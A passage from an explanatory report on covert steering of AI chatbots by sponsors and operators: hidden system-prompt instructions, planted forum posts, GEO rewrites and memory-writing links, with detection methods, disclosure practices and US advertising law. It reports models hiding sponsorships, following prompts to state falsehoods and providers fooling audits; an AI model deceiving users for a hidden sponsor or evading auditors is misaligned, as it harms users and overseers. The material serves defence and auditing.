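| Basic income, one open conversation | Yes | 0.36 |
| Social media, hidden instruction | Yes | 0.17 |
| Basic income, hidden instruction, people reached | Usually not | 0.068 |
| Basic income, hidden instruction, everyone | Usually not | 0.034 |

The hidden instruction about social media had about five times the average effect of the one about basic income. Its effect was still 0.10 after three weeks but had faded to about 0.03 after nine weeks, which was no longer significant. The comparison is imperfect because the topics differ and the comparison group for social media used a chatbot instructed to give both sides. Still, this result and the city budget result make it unlikely that political opinions are too firm for a hidden instruction to change.

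One open conversation changed the hypothetical vote by 21 points, which is also not far below the 34-point change in book choices. When people are already discussing the subject, the effects on political and shopping choices look much more alike than they do in the headline results.

But reach can't be the whole explanation, because even people who saw the argument about basic income changed their opinions much less than those who had the open conversation. The kind of request probably matters too. When a shopper asks the chatbot for help choosing among unfamiliar books, a slight preference is enough to settle the choice. Participants in the political experiment already had an opinion, hadn't asked for help with it, and got a sentence or two against it in the middle of something else. Neither experiment can separate the effect of the kind of request from the effects of length and timing.

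The experiments also differed by design in whether the steering was sure to reach participants. Salvi and colleagues had every participant choose a book with an assistant, so all of them were certain to encounter it. Over eight weeks of ordinary use, a line about office chairs might come up as rarely as one about basic income. That rarity would matter much less to ErgoChair than to a political campaign, because people who ask about office chairs are likely to buy one. The people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

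Some voters do resemble shoppers, though. A voter who asks which of two unfamiliar candidates to support in a primary, such as Dustin Lloyd or Tanya Lakins, wants a recommendation and has few opinions to set against it. We can infer little from the basic income result about how far a steered answer would move that voter. Election conversations can also be a small share of the total and still involve many people, each asking once. On the researchers' chatbot, only 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterm elections, but that came to 1,501 conversations among 3,160 participants.

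## How steering can be detected

Most people who used the sponsored book assistant noticed no bias, so detection falls mainly to outside auditors, security staff and the companies that run chatbots. They can look for steering in the pages a chatbot reads, links that contain prompts, and the chatbot's answers and instructions.

### Filters for planted and optimised pages

An operator can try to remove suspect text before the model reads it. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three defences against their planted forum texts.

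The simplest defense was to block eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This stops any attack that depends on those sites, but Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the lost results. It retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, although their quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and could miss the loss of first-hand advice. That is plausible for a question like how to cancel Xfinity, but they didn't measure it. Blocking these sites also doesn't stop attacks through other sites where the public can post.

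The second defence used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Some older attacks relied on near-gibberish strings, which have high perplexity. The researchers compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones, and the planted ones had lower perplexity because a language model had written the additions in smooth prose. A filter that removes improbable text would therefore remove real customers' comments first. Removing the most probable text instead wouldn't help much. Given one planted and one genuine snippet, the best of three such measures would identify the planted one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

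The third defence compared finished reports with clean ones. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, reports that mentioned the invented product scored 0.86–0.89 against the clean report on the same question. Clean reports on different questions within one topic scored 0.72–0.80 against each other. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. But the planted text changes only a sentence or two, and an operator wouldn't normally have a clean copy to compare.

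A language model could also check pages for planted text. The researchers estimate that checking only user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the agents' model calls, and checking all pages would add 33–61%. They didn't test how many planted texts this would catch.

A filter trained specifically on GEO did much better. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents GEO Defender, which trains the reranker on sets of three pages: an ordinary page, the same page rewritten for GEO, and another ordinary page on the same subject. The reranker learns to rank both ordinary pages above the rewritten one. GEO Defender also gives the answering model written advice about which sources to rely on. Another language model compiled this advice by comparing earlier successes and failures.

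The test used 616 sets of ten pages, each with one rewritten page, and five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of ordinary pages, relative to answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The fixed warning worked best on GPT-5.5, where use of the rewritten page fell from 45.5% to 36.4%. But use of ordinary pages also fell, from 89.7% to 71.7%, so the warning seems to have made the model less likely to use sources in general. GEO Defender also substantially protected against four rewriting methods not in its training examples.

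The 6.2% is only partly reassuring, because the rewrites kept the original pages' facts and the test counted any use of a rewritten page as a successful attack, whether or not it misled anyone. The reranker passed five of the ten pages to the model, so a page chosen at random would have reached it half the time. GEO Defender therefore makes rewritten pages far less likely than ordinary ones to reach the model, and it would probably do the same to a truthful page that a chair maker had hired an agency to tidy up. *SafeGEO* found that honest rewrites did almost no harm to buyers, but a filter that reacts to style can't separate them from deceptive ones.

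### Links that write to memory

The "Summarize with AI" buttons leave clearer evidence, because the link's address contains the whole prompt. Microsoft has published searches that business customers can run on their email and Teams messages. Each search finds links to chatbots, decodes the prompt and flags words such as "remember", "trusted", "authoritative" and "cite". Another search lists the employees who clicked such links.

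Microsoft gives no error rates for these searches. They would flag a harmless link that asks a chatbot to cite its sources, and would miss a request to save something if the request used none of the listed words. The sample searches cover a week and can extend to 30 days, but a saved note can influence answers for much longer. A button on a web page won't appear in email records, but a company can run the same check on its web traffic and browser histories.

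A click doesn't prove that the chatbot saved anything, so someone still has to check its list of memories. Microsoft also suggests asking the chatbot to explain a suspicious recommendation. The explanation might reveal the note about ErgoChair, but even if it doesn't, a note could still be there.

### Chance, wording and the choice of chatbot

A chatbot's answers vary even without interference because the model usually picks each piece of its reply at random from the likely continuations, with likelier ones coming up more often. When the chatbot writes a search query, a small difference in wording can bring up different pages, which change the rest of the answer.

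Researchers often measure how much answers vary by dividing the number of items that two answers share by the number that appear in either. If two answers cite three websites each and have one in common, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put 32 Swiss consumer questions to four chatbots and search tools every day for about six weeks. Average overlap in sources was 34–42% from one day to the next, depending on the subject, and 32–43% when they repeated questions within 24 hours. Chance therefore explains most of the daily change, and a new set of sources the next day is not a sign that someone has steered the answers.

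The top recommendation can also change when the same question is asked again. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with 50 runs of each question per chatbot and country. Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. Eight runs were nearly always enough to identify the most common first item when it led by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

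Rewording a question adds variation too, though it is hard to say how much. The table gives the full results of a test in which Wen and colleagues reworded 30 questions, changing about 13% of the words.

| Model | Pairs with different cited websites | Average share of websites not in common |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Lite | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 68% |
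| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 13% |

Wen and colleagues attribute these changes to the wording, but they report no comparison with repeats of the identical question. In Schulte's data, two ChatGPT answers to an identical question differed in 77% of their sources on average, more than GPT-5.4's answers differ here after rewording. The questions and versions differ, so this is only a rough check, but chance could account for much of the table. GPT-4o's two percentages match, so whenever the websites it cited changed, the two answers had none in common. This would happen if it often cited one site or none, so its low figures don't necessarily mean that it is stable.

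Comparing chatbots with each other is a weak test for steering, because their answers can differ consistently without it. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every answer. Perplexity named the same three other sports every time, although nobody has an obvious reason to suppress Kambala.

### How many answers an audit needs

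Suppose an auditor suspects that ChatGPT has begun to favour ErgoChair, and wants to tell a recommendation rate of 20% in May from one of 30% in June. A 5% significance level means accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. A power of 80% means an 80% chance of noticing the change if it is real. For rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, the number of runs needed in each month is

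$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With $\bar p=0.25$, this gives

$$n\approx\frac{(1.200+0.512)^2}{0.10^2}\approx 293$$

The auditor therefore needs about 293 answers in May and the same number in June. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,094 answers a month, while detecting a jump from 20% to 60% would take only about 23. Asking twenty times before Dustin Lloyd published his page and twenty times after could have revealed a large change but not a modest one.

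All 586 answers would cost about $19 at the prices Wen and colleagues list for GPT-5.4 with web search ($325 for 10,000 questions). Those prices are for OpenAI's programming interface, though, not the ChatGPT app.

An auditor who checks many products needs more answers about each one to keep false alarms rare. Testing 20 unrelated products at the 5% significance level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Dividing the threshold by 20 brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but the auditor then needs about 559 answers per product each month.

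The calculation also covers only one wording of the question. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the variation in stability came from differences between questions, and that questions written by researchers got more stable answers than other questions did. An auditor should therefore use many real wordings, and the same ones in both months. It also helps to ask about a few unrelated products. If recommendations for printers shift as much as those for chairs, a general update is a more likely explanation than a deal with ErgoChair.

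Political steering is harder to reduce to a single rate. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a method that compares whole answers:

1. Ask the same questions several times in each of two periods.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding, average the embeddings for each period, and measure how similar the two averages are.
3. Shuffle the answers to each question between the periods, recalculate the similarity, and repeat this many times.
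4. Report a change if the real averages are less similar than at least 95% of the shuffled ones.

Researchers compared neutral system prompts with ones that gave the model a religious outlook or a belief in a conspiracy theory. The conspiracy prompts included an instruction not to mention the belief, and the test questions weren't about it. Another test used a real Grok system prompt. Across all experiments, their detection method detected 444 of 454 changed prompts and gave false alarms in 5 of 196 cases where the prompt hadn't changed.

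Those results are excellent, but the researchers collected both sets of answers under controlled conditions. On a live chatbot, model updates and the day's news would also trigger a detection. The method shows that answers have changed, but not whom the change favours. It also needs answers from before the steering began, so it would find nothing if the furniture shop's assistant had favoured ErgoChair since its first day.

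### Detecting advertisements in the text

A detector that examines a single answer doesn't need a baseline to compare it with. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on answers from search chatbots, some of which contained advertisements inserted by language models, in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*. They then changed the style of the advertisements and the models that wrote them, as an advertiser trying to avoid detection might.

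Covert advertisements that gave factual reasons for buying were the hardest to find. The best detector, which labels the individual words that belong to an advertisement, still found 98.9% of those written by newer models. A smaller detector, which classifies pairs of sentences, dropped from 93.8% on the original advertisements to 62.7% on the newer ones. A random forest, a simple method light enough to run in an ad blocker on a phone, dropped from 91.4% to 43.0%.

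Almost a third of the answers in the test contained an advertisement. If only 100 in 10,000 did, the best detector would find 99 of them and wrongly flag roughly 20 other answers. The random forest would find 43 and wrongly flag about 530, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

Even the best detector probably wouldn't protect Alice from the furniture shop, because it was trained to find promotional sentences that a model had added to a finished answer. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant recommend ErgoChair and leave out the $290 chair, there is no added sentence to find. A sincere recommendation can also use exactly the same words as a paid one.

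### Asking for the system prompt

Auditors sometimes try to get a chatbot to reveal its instructions. A line about favouring ErgoChair is a good lead, but the model could have invented a plausible prompt. A denial is even weaker evidence, because a shop that hides a sponsor can easily instruct the chatbot not to reveal its prompt, and *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such instructions are effective.

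A recovered prompt can be close to the original but incomplete. *Just Ask* (2026) compared the prompt it recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast with the one xAI had published, and found a similarity in meaning of 0.89 out of 1. That is enough to learn the general design, but the recovered text could still lack a sponsor's instruction, which may be a single sentence in a prompt of several pages. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that recovery also gets less accurate as prompts grow longer and more structured.

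Some companies publish their prompts voluntarily, but the published prompt may not be the one in use. The company may have edited it since, may use another version for some users, or may add instructions elsewhere in the software. An outsider can run the published prompt on the same model and use the shuffling test above to check whether the answers match the live chatbot's. Levin and colleagues designed that test in 2025 to find out whether two services used the same prompt. A mismatch would not prove that the prompts differ, because the live chatbot might have different search results or a newer version of the model.

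### Verifying the model and the prompt

Most work on verification tests whether a service runs the model it advertises, since a reseller can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with those from the model maker's own interface, using questions near the limit of the model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 cases with no substitution. The method uses the model maker's answers as its reference, and no such reference exists for checking the model maker.

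Hidden system prompts can cause false alarms in such tests. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that two earlier methods, which compare the wording of answers, wrongly flagged honest providers that had only added a system prompt, with false-alarm rates of 67% and 53%. The paper's own method gives a model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and records which one it picks. Its false-alarm rate was 7%, because a system prompt seldom changes these choices.

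Mistaken accusations that a provider is running the wrong model can help detect covert steering. If the wording test finds a difference and the tool test doesn't, the provider is probably running the right model with extra instructions. Wang and colleagues found that such disagreements on commercial services were consistent with the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the service counted in a request. A count higher than the user's own text can explain suggests that the provider added something, but doesn't show what.

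Continuous monitoring can be very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token and track the probabilities the model assigns to the possible tokens. Their method can detect a single step of further training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But it requires an interface that returns the probabilities, and a detected change could come from either an edited prompt or a retrained model.

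A provider can also try to evade detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognise test questions and answer them with the advertised model, or mix answers from two models to make the difference harder to spot. A furniture shop could similarly leave out the sponsor's line whenever a customer seems to be an auditor.

Specialised hardware offers stronger evidence. The processor runs the software in an isolated area, calculates a fingerprint of the code and data it has loaded, and signs a report that outsiders can check against an approved version. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that this evidence depends on the hardware and on trust in its manufacturer. The signed report shows which code is running but not whether it is harmless, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains. To rule out a sponsor's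 instruction, the fingerprint would have to cover the complete prompt, and someone independent would have to read that prompt.

A signature on the answer alone doesn't rule out a hidden prompt. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records that link each request to its answer, but states that they don't prove "that no hidden prompt exists".

### Finding the cause of a shifted answer

Once an audit has established a shift in a chatbot's answers, the cause could be training, the system prompt, retrieval or memory. Auditors can separate these by changing one and holding the others fixed, with enough runs before and after the change to rule out chance.

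| Comparison | A difference points to | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's account with memory on and off | Memory | Alice |
| The same question with search on and off | Retrieval, or instructions about using sources | Anyone, if the product allows it |
| The same model with an old and a new published prompt | The system prompt | Outsiders, if the model maker offers that model separately |
| The same saved pages, with and without ErgoChair's page | That page | Outsiders approximately, by supplying the text themselves |
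| An old and a new model with the same prompt and pages | Training | Outsiders, while both models remain available |
| The live system with and without one line of its unpublished prompt | That line | Only the operator |
| The live system with its old and new search software | Changes in retrieval | Only the operator, or its search supplier |
| Records of the exact prompt, pages and memories behind one answer | Whatever differs from an earlier record | Only the operator |

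An operator that uses another company's model can test its own system prompt for steering, but only the model's maker can trace a shift in the answers to particular training data.

A lack of citations does not show that a chatbot's answer came only from its training. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes a test in which four of 16 questions produced no citations in any of ten runs, although the model could search the web. The model may have searched without showing it or used a page without citing it.

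One cause can also act through another. Chen and Koudas found that brands a model learned in training end up in its search queries, so an auditor who turns search off also removes part of training's influence. When xAI told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, a comparison of sources would have shown a change in retrieval, even though the cause was a line in the prompt.

Suppose ErgoChair's share of ChatGPT's recommendations rises from 20% in May to 30% in June. A new account with no memories also gives 30%, which rules out Alice's saved memories as the cause. With search off, the share is 10% in both months, so the rise depends on search. ErgoChair may have published better pages, OpenAI may have changed its search software, or a new instruction may have changed how the model treats sources. An outside auditor can test the first explanation by giving the model the same pages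 without ErgoChair's new ones. Only OpenAI can test the other two on the live system. If an instruction caused the rise, finding out whether ErgoChair paid for it would require contracts and emails, because a paid instruction and an unpaid one have the same effect on the answers.

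## What companies disclose and forbid

Auditors would have much less to work out if operators published their instructions. A few companies do so voluntarily, and model makers have rules about what operators may tell a model to do.

### Published system prompts

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024 and promised to keep them up to date, according to *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024). xAI followed in May 2025, after Grok made unprompted remarks about South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and to let the public comment on every change. It also promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

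*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, with the previous one. The new prompt added rules about lyrics, which appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. It also added a paragraph on illegal drugs that let Claude refer people to DanceSafe, TripSit and PsychonautWiki, three outside websites about drugs. Willison used a script to check every earlier prompt on record and found no web addresses other than Anthropic's own. He wondered whether the three sites would now get more visitors.

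There is no sign that the sites paid to be named, and the obvious purpose is to keep drug users safe. But an auditor would look for lines that name outside organisations, and a similar line naming an office-chair maker would have raised questions.

Anthropic doesn't publish all of its system prompts, though. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use other versions, which it doesn't publish. Those versions matter most for Alice's question about chairs, because they can affect how Claude treats the pages it finds. Willison also notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for two other products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. When he asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published text, its answer described further blocks of instructions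 on memory, web search and citations. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but Anthropic's page confirms that unpublished versions exist.

xAI's record has a more serious gap. It blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 partly on an instruction that included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, points out that this text appears nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published. The company was updating its public files by hand, and he urged it to publish each new prompt automatically when it takes effect. Without that, people who relied on the files in July would have been studying the wrong prompt.

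Other large companies disclosed less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared AI companies in July 2025. One part of the comparison, *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), found no disclosure of system prompts by OpenAI or Google DeepMind for their leading systems. Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download their models, so whoever runs a copy can write its prompt, but neither disclosed the prompt for its own service. In November, the institute also found no disclosure by the Chinese companies Alibaba and Z.ai.

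OpenAI announces some system prompt changes, but it decides which ones to mention. In January 2026, it announced in its *Model Release Notes* that a system prompt update would make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The notice didn't include the new text.

### What stays private when a shop builds on a model

Alice can't learn anything about the furniture shop's assistant from the published prompts for Claude or Grok, because the shop writes its own prompt and can keep it secret. The shop has some good reasons for secrecy, since competitors could copy the prompt and customers could search the refund rules for loopholes.

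Model makers can also keep their own additions private. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's programming interface, and it answered correctly although he hadn't supplied it. He then added his own system prompt, "speak french", and GPT-5 gave the same date in French, so his prompt had not replaced a hidden one from OpenAI. Another user extracted what seems to be the rest of the hidden text, which covered harmless matters such as the length of answers. Willison said he would be much more comfortable if OpenAI documented it.

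xAI has published the text it adds when other businesses use Grok, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic says only that the updates to its published prompts don't apply to its programming interface. A shop that wanted to assure Alice that its assistant had no sponsor could publish its own prompt, but it might have to take the model maker's word for the rest.

### What operators may tell a model to do

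OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars models from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI or any other model provider, and operators cannot override this rule. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should explain that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI also forbids a model to steer users towards "an agenda of its own", including by concealing relevant facts.

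Neither rule clearly protects Alice from ErgoChair. They concern goals that a model adopts without being told to, whereas a sponsor's line is an instruction from the shop. OpenAI gives operators much more freedom than it gives the model, as its examples show:

| Instruction or request | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| A shop tells the model to promote its own products and not to bring up other shops | Allowed |
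| An operator tells the model to oppose affirmative action when users ask its opinion | Allowed, although the user may not know about the instruction |
| An operator tells the model to keep its instructions confidential | Allowed, but the model should normally refuse to answer rather than lie |
| A user wants a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Forbidden |
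| A user wants posts that stir anti-government feeling among young Britons | Forbidden |

In politics, OpenAI objects mainly to targeting individual voters. A campaign may not use the model to exploit a particular voter's fears, but an operator can apparently give everyone the same slanted answers without disclosing the slant. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself. It says outside customisation there must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

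OpenAI warns that "some forms of intentional deception" violate its separate usage policies and may lead to action against an operator's account. It is unclear how this applies to the furniture shop. Telling the assistant to recommend ErgoChair resembles the permitted example of a shop promoting its own products, but telling it to deny that ErgoChair pays the shop looks like deception. The most likely instruction, to recommend the chair and not mention the payment, falls between the two.

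Suppose Alice asks the assistant whether ErgoChair is paying the shop. If the shop has marked the deal as confidential, the model should normally decline to answer, which might make her suspicious. But OpenAI allows the model to lie as a last resort when even a refusal would reveal information that an operator has explicitly made confidential. This exception could arguably cover Alice's question, because a shop with nothing to hide would have no reason to refuse to answer.

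OpenAI justifies giving operators broad freedom partly by saying it expects those who restrict users too much to lose customers. This is reasonable for an assistant that keeps refusing to help, because users will notice, but it is less convincing for a hidden sponsor, because customers who don't notice the bias have no reason to leave. These rules date from October 2025, and the later changes OpenAI lists, up to August 2026, mostly concern teenagers and how models handle false premises.

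Anthropic's written policy is firmer. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 lets operators restrict and customise the model but not turn it against users' basic interests. It also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing people in ways it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. ErgoChair's line seems to fail that test. Yet Claude 4.5 Opus, which Anthropic released two months before the constitution, almost never disclosed the sponsorship in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment. The experiment is worth repeating on newer models to see whether the rule has made a difference.

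### How companies find and punish breaches

A model maker can train its models to refuse bad instructions, but the training is imperfect. OpenAI admits that its released models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely the models follow it.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors and more often followed system prompts that instructed it to make claims it knew to be false. The public version, Fable 5.1, may have the same problem, because the two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

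The other way to enforce the rules is to act against the operator. OpenAI uses automated monitoring to look for violations of its usage policies. It is well placed to find a line promoting a sponsor, because a shop that uses its programming interface sends the system prompt to OpenAI's servers. But OpenAI can't tell from the words "our partner" whether the partner paid the shop, or whether the shop discloses the deal elsewhere on its website. A company that runs an open model on its own computers sends nothing to the model maker.

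xAI's promises dealt with a different problem, its own employees. The review process it already had in May 2025 failed because someone bypassed it. The extra checks and the monitoring team didn't prevent the July posts, which shows how little a promise of internal control is worth to outsiders who can't inspect the controls.

### Advertisements next to the answer

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. They appear in a labelled section below the answer, for logged-in adults in the United States on the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan, according to AIBars' *OpenAI Flips the Switch*. More expensive plans and plans for businesses and schools have no advertisements. The AI Track's *OpenAI Officially Introduces Ads in ChatGPT* reports that free users can opt out in exchange for fewer messages a day, and that OpenAI promises advertisements will not affect ChatGPT's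 answers.

Since 2024, Google has shown labelled advertisements in some of its AI Overviews, closer to the generated text than the advertisements in ChatGPT are. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of advertising.

OpenAI's promise matters more than the position of the advertisement, because the label covers only the advertisement. Outsiders could test the promise, but comparing a free account with a paid one is a poor way to do it because the plans can run different models. For example, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol available only on paid plans when it introduced the model in July 2026.

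A fairer test would compare free accounts that have opted out of advertisements with free accounts that haven't. It would still miss a deal that moved ErgoChair up for everyone. To look for such a deal, the auditor would have to compare answers from before and after ErgoChair began advertising, and rule out other causes such as new web pages.

OpenAI's promise covers only the advertising that OpenAI sells. Even if OpenAI keeps it, ErgoChair can buy a labelled advertisement and also pay an agency to get its chair into the answer above the advertisement.

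### Google's rule against manipulating AI answers

By June 2026, Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine (Southern, 2026, *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*). Southern cites the Cornell study of planted forum comments as evidence that this rule is hard to enforce at the source.

A search engine can demote a spammer's website, but a comment planted on Reddit sits on a page that belongs to Reddit and may also contain useful advice from real customers. Removing the whole thread would remove that advice too. Planted comments are hard to pick out individually, and the filters that the Cornell researchers tested couldn't do it reliably.

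Google would also have to work out who planted the comment. If it punished ErgoChair for every suspicious recommendation of its chairs, a rival could get ErgoChair punished by posting clumsy recommendations itself.

A penalty in Google's search results may not matter much elsewhere, because many pages that influence ChatGPT already rank poorly on Google. The rule is probably most useful against companies that publish hundreds of self-serving lists on their own websites, because Google can see who is responsible and those sites have rankings to lose.

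### Labels inside the answer

An advertisement below the answer has a label because OpenAI sold it. Wen and colleagues want chatbots to label the answer itself when its evidence or framing reflects a significant commercial connection. To avoid guesswork, the label would depend on clear signals in the sources:

- links with affiliate or tracking codes, which typically earn the publisher a commission
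- code on the page that marks a link as sponsored
- machine-readable information about who funded the page

The chatbot would show a label only if a source with such a signal was in the text the model answers from, or if the answer cited that source for an important claim. The label would include a short note that a commercial connection doesn't make the information wrong.

Critics object that no detector is reliable enough, so a chatbot would mislabel honest sources. They also argue that labels reduce trust whether or not the information is true, and that platforms should instead fight manipulation directly. Wen and colleagues reply that errors are a reason to label narrowly, not to leave commercial influence hidden.

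An invented example shows what narrow labelling gains and loses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers rely on a paid source. A broad detector finds 45 of them but also flags 95 of the other 950 answers. A narrow one finds only 15 and wrongly flags 2. The share of labels that are correct, called precision, is

$$\text{broad: }\frac{45}{45+95}\approx 32\%\qquad\text{narrow: }\frac{15}{15+2}\approx 88\%$$

The narrow label is much fairer to honest publishers, but it misses 35 of the 50 paid sources, and it would tend to miss the ones that hide the payment. A reviewer who openly marks her affiliate links would get a label, while an agency posing as a happy customer would leave no signal and go unlabeled. Alice might then trust the agency's comment more because it had no label.

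Wen and colleagues recognise that companies can gain by hiding their motives, and propose that platforms demote or exclude sources that conceal commercial influence. That would help if platforms could find these sources, but finding them is also the problem with Google's spam policy. The proposal therefore works best where commercial influence is already partly disclosed, as in an affiliate review whose disclosure disappears when a chatbot summarises it. This is still worth fixing, because the publisher did disclose the influence.

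The book experiment, which suggested that labels barely change what people do, was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect, and a different label might do better. Wen and colleagues suggest testing different wordings and positions before choosing a label, and measuring whether users understand the commercial connection, look at alternatives and trust the answer. Labels can also benefit shoppers who ignore them, because auditors and journalists can count and check the labels.

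The objection about false alarms mostly doesn't apply to payments to the operator. The furniture shop knows whether ErgoChair pays it, so it doesn't need a detector. It could have its assistant say "ErgoChair pays us to promote this chair" whenever the arrangement applies, and the label would always be correct. But a shop willing to hide the payment has no reason to add the label voluntarily.

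## Laws on undisclosed advertising and political influence

A shop that hides a sponsor's payment may be breaking the law, even though few of the relevant laws mention chatbots. Most are older rules against deceiving customers. These rules apply well to ErgoChair's paid web pages and fairly well to a sponsor's line in the furniture shop's system prompt, but rarely to hidden political instructions, such as Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump.

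### Deceptive advertising in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Leaving out information can also be deceptive. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so Alice couldn't sue ErgoChair under it herself.

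The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how section 5 of the FTC Act applies to recommendations. The guides are not laws, but a company that ignores them risks an FTC case. They define an endorsement as a promotional message that people are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser must disclose any connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much people trust the message. Online, the disclosure must be impossible to miss, so putting it behind a link labelled "more" isn't enough.

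Several of the FTC's examples closely resemble what ErgoChair or its agency might do:

| What ErgoChair might do | The FTC's example | The FTC's position |
|---|---|---|
| Praise its chair on a forum as an ordinary user | A robot maker's employee promotes its new product on a discussion board | The employee must disclose the job |
| Run a review site that looks independent | A trampoline maker sets up an "institute" that reviews its own and rival trampolines | Deceptive |
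| Cite an expert body that it invented | A car-parts maker claims approval from an "American Institute of Science" that it runs itself | Deceptive |
| Buy fake complaints about a rival | An exterminator pays for negative reviews of competitors | Not an endorsement, but can still be deceptive |

The agency can be liable too if it spreads claims it should know are deceptive or hires people who don't disclose that they work for the seller.

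If ErgoChair puts a ranked list on its own website and its name is on the page, readers can see who wrote it, and the FTC would have a case only if the list misled them in some other way, such as by citing invented test results. But ChatGPT may repeat the ranking without naming ErgoChair as the source. The nearest example in the guides is an eye clinic that reposts a tennis player's paid praise and must repeat the disclosure if it doesn't show in the repost. The clinic knows about the payment because it made it, but a chatbot's operator usually doesn't know who paid for a page.

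### LendEDU's rankings for sale

From 2014, LendEDU ran a website comparing student loans and other financial products. It called its rankings "objective" and "unbiased", according to the Federal Trade Commission's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020). In its complaint, the Commission alleged that LendEDU sold positions in the rankings to the highest bidder while telling visitors that payments from advertisers didn't affect its information.

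According to a passage of the complaint quoted by Mondaq, Google also showed a "featured snippet" from LendEDU's list to people who searched for "best student loan refinance companies". Google's software selects these extracts from web pages. Google hadn't sold the space, so it didn't label the extract as an advertisement. A lender's payment had therefore influenced what looked like a neutral answer from Google, just as ErgoChair's payment to a review site could influence an answer from ChatGPT.

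The FTC also accused LendEDU of faking positive reviews of itself. Of its 126 reviews on the site Trustpilot, 90% allegedly came from employees, their families and friends, or other associates, and all of those gave five stars.

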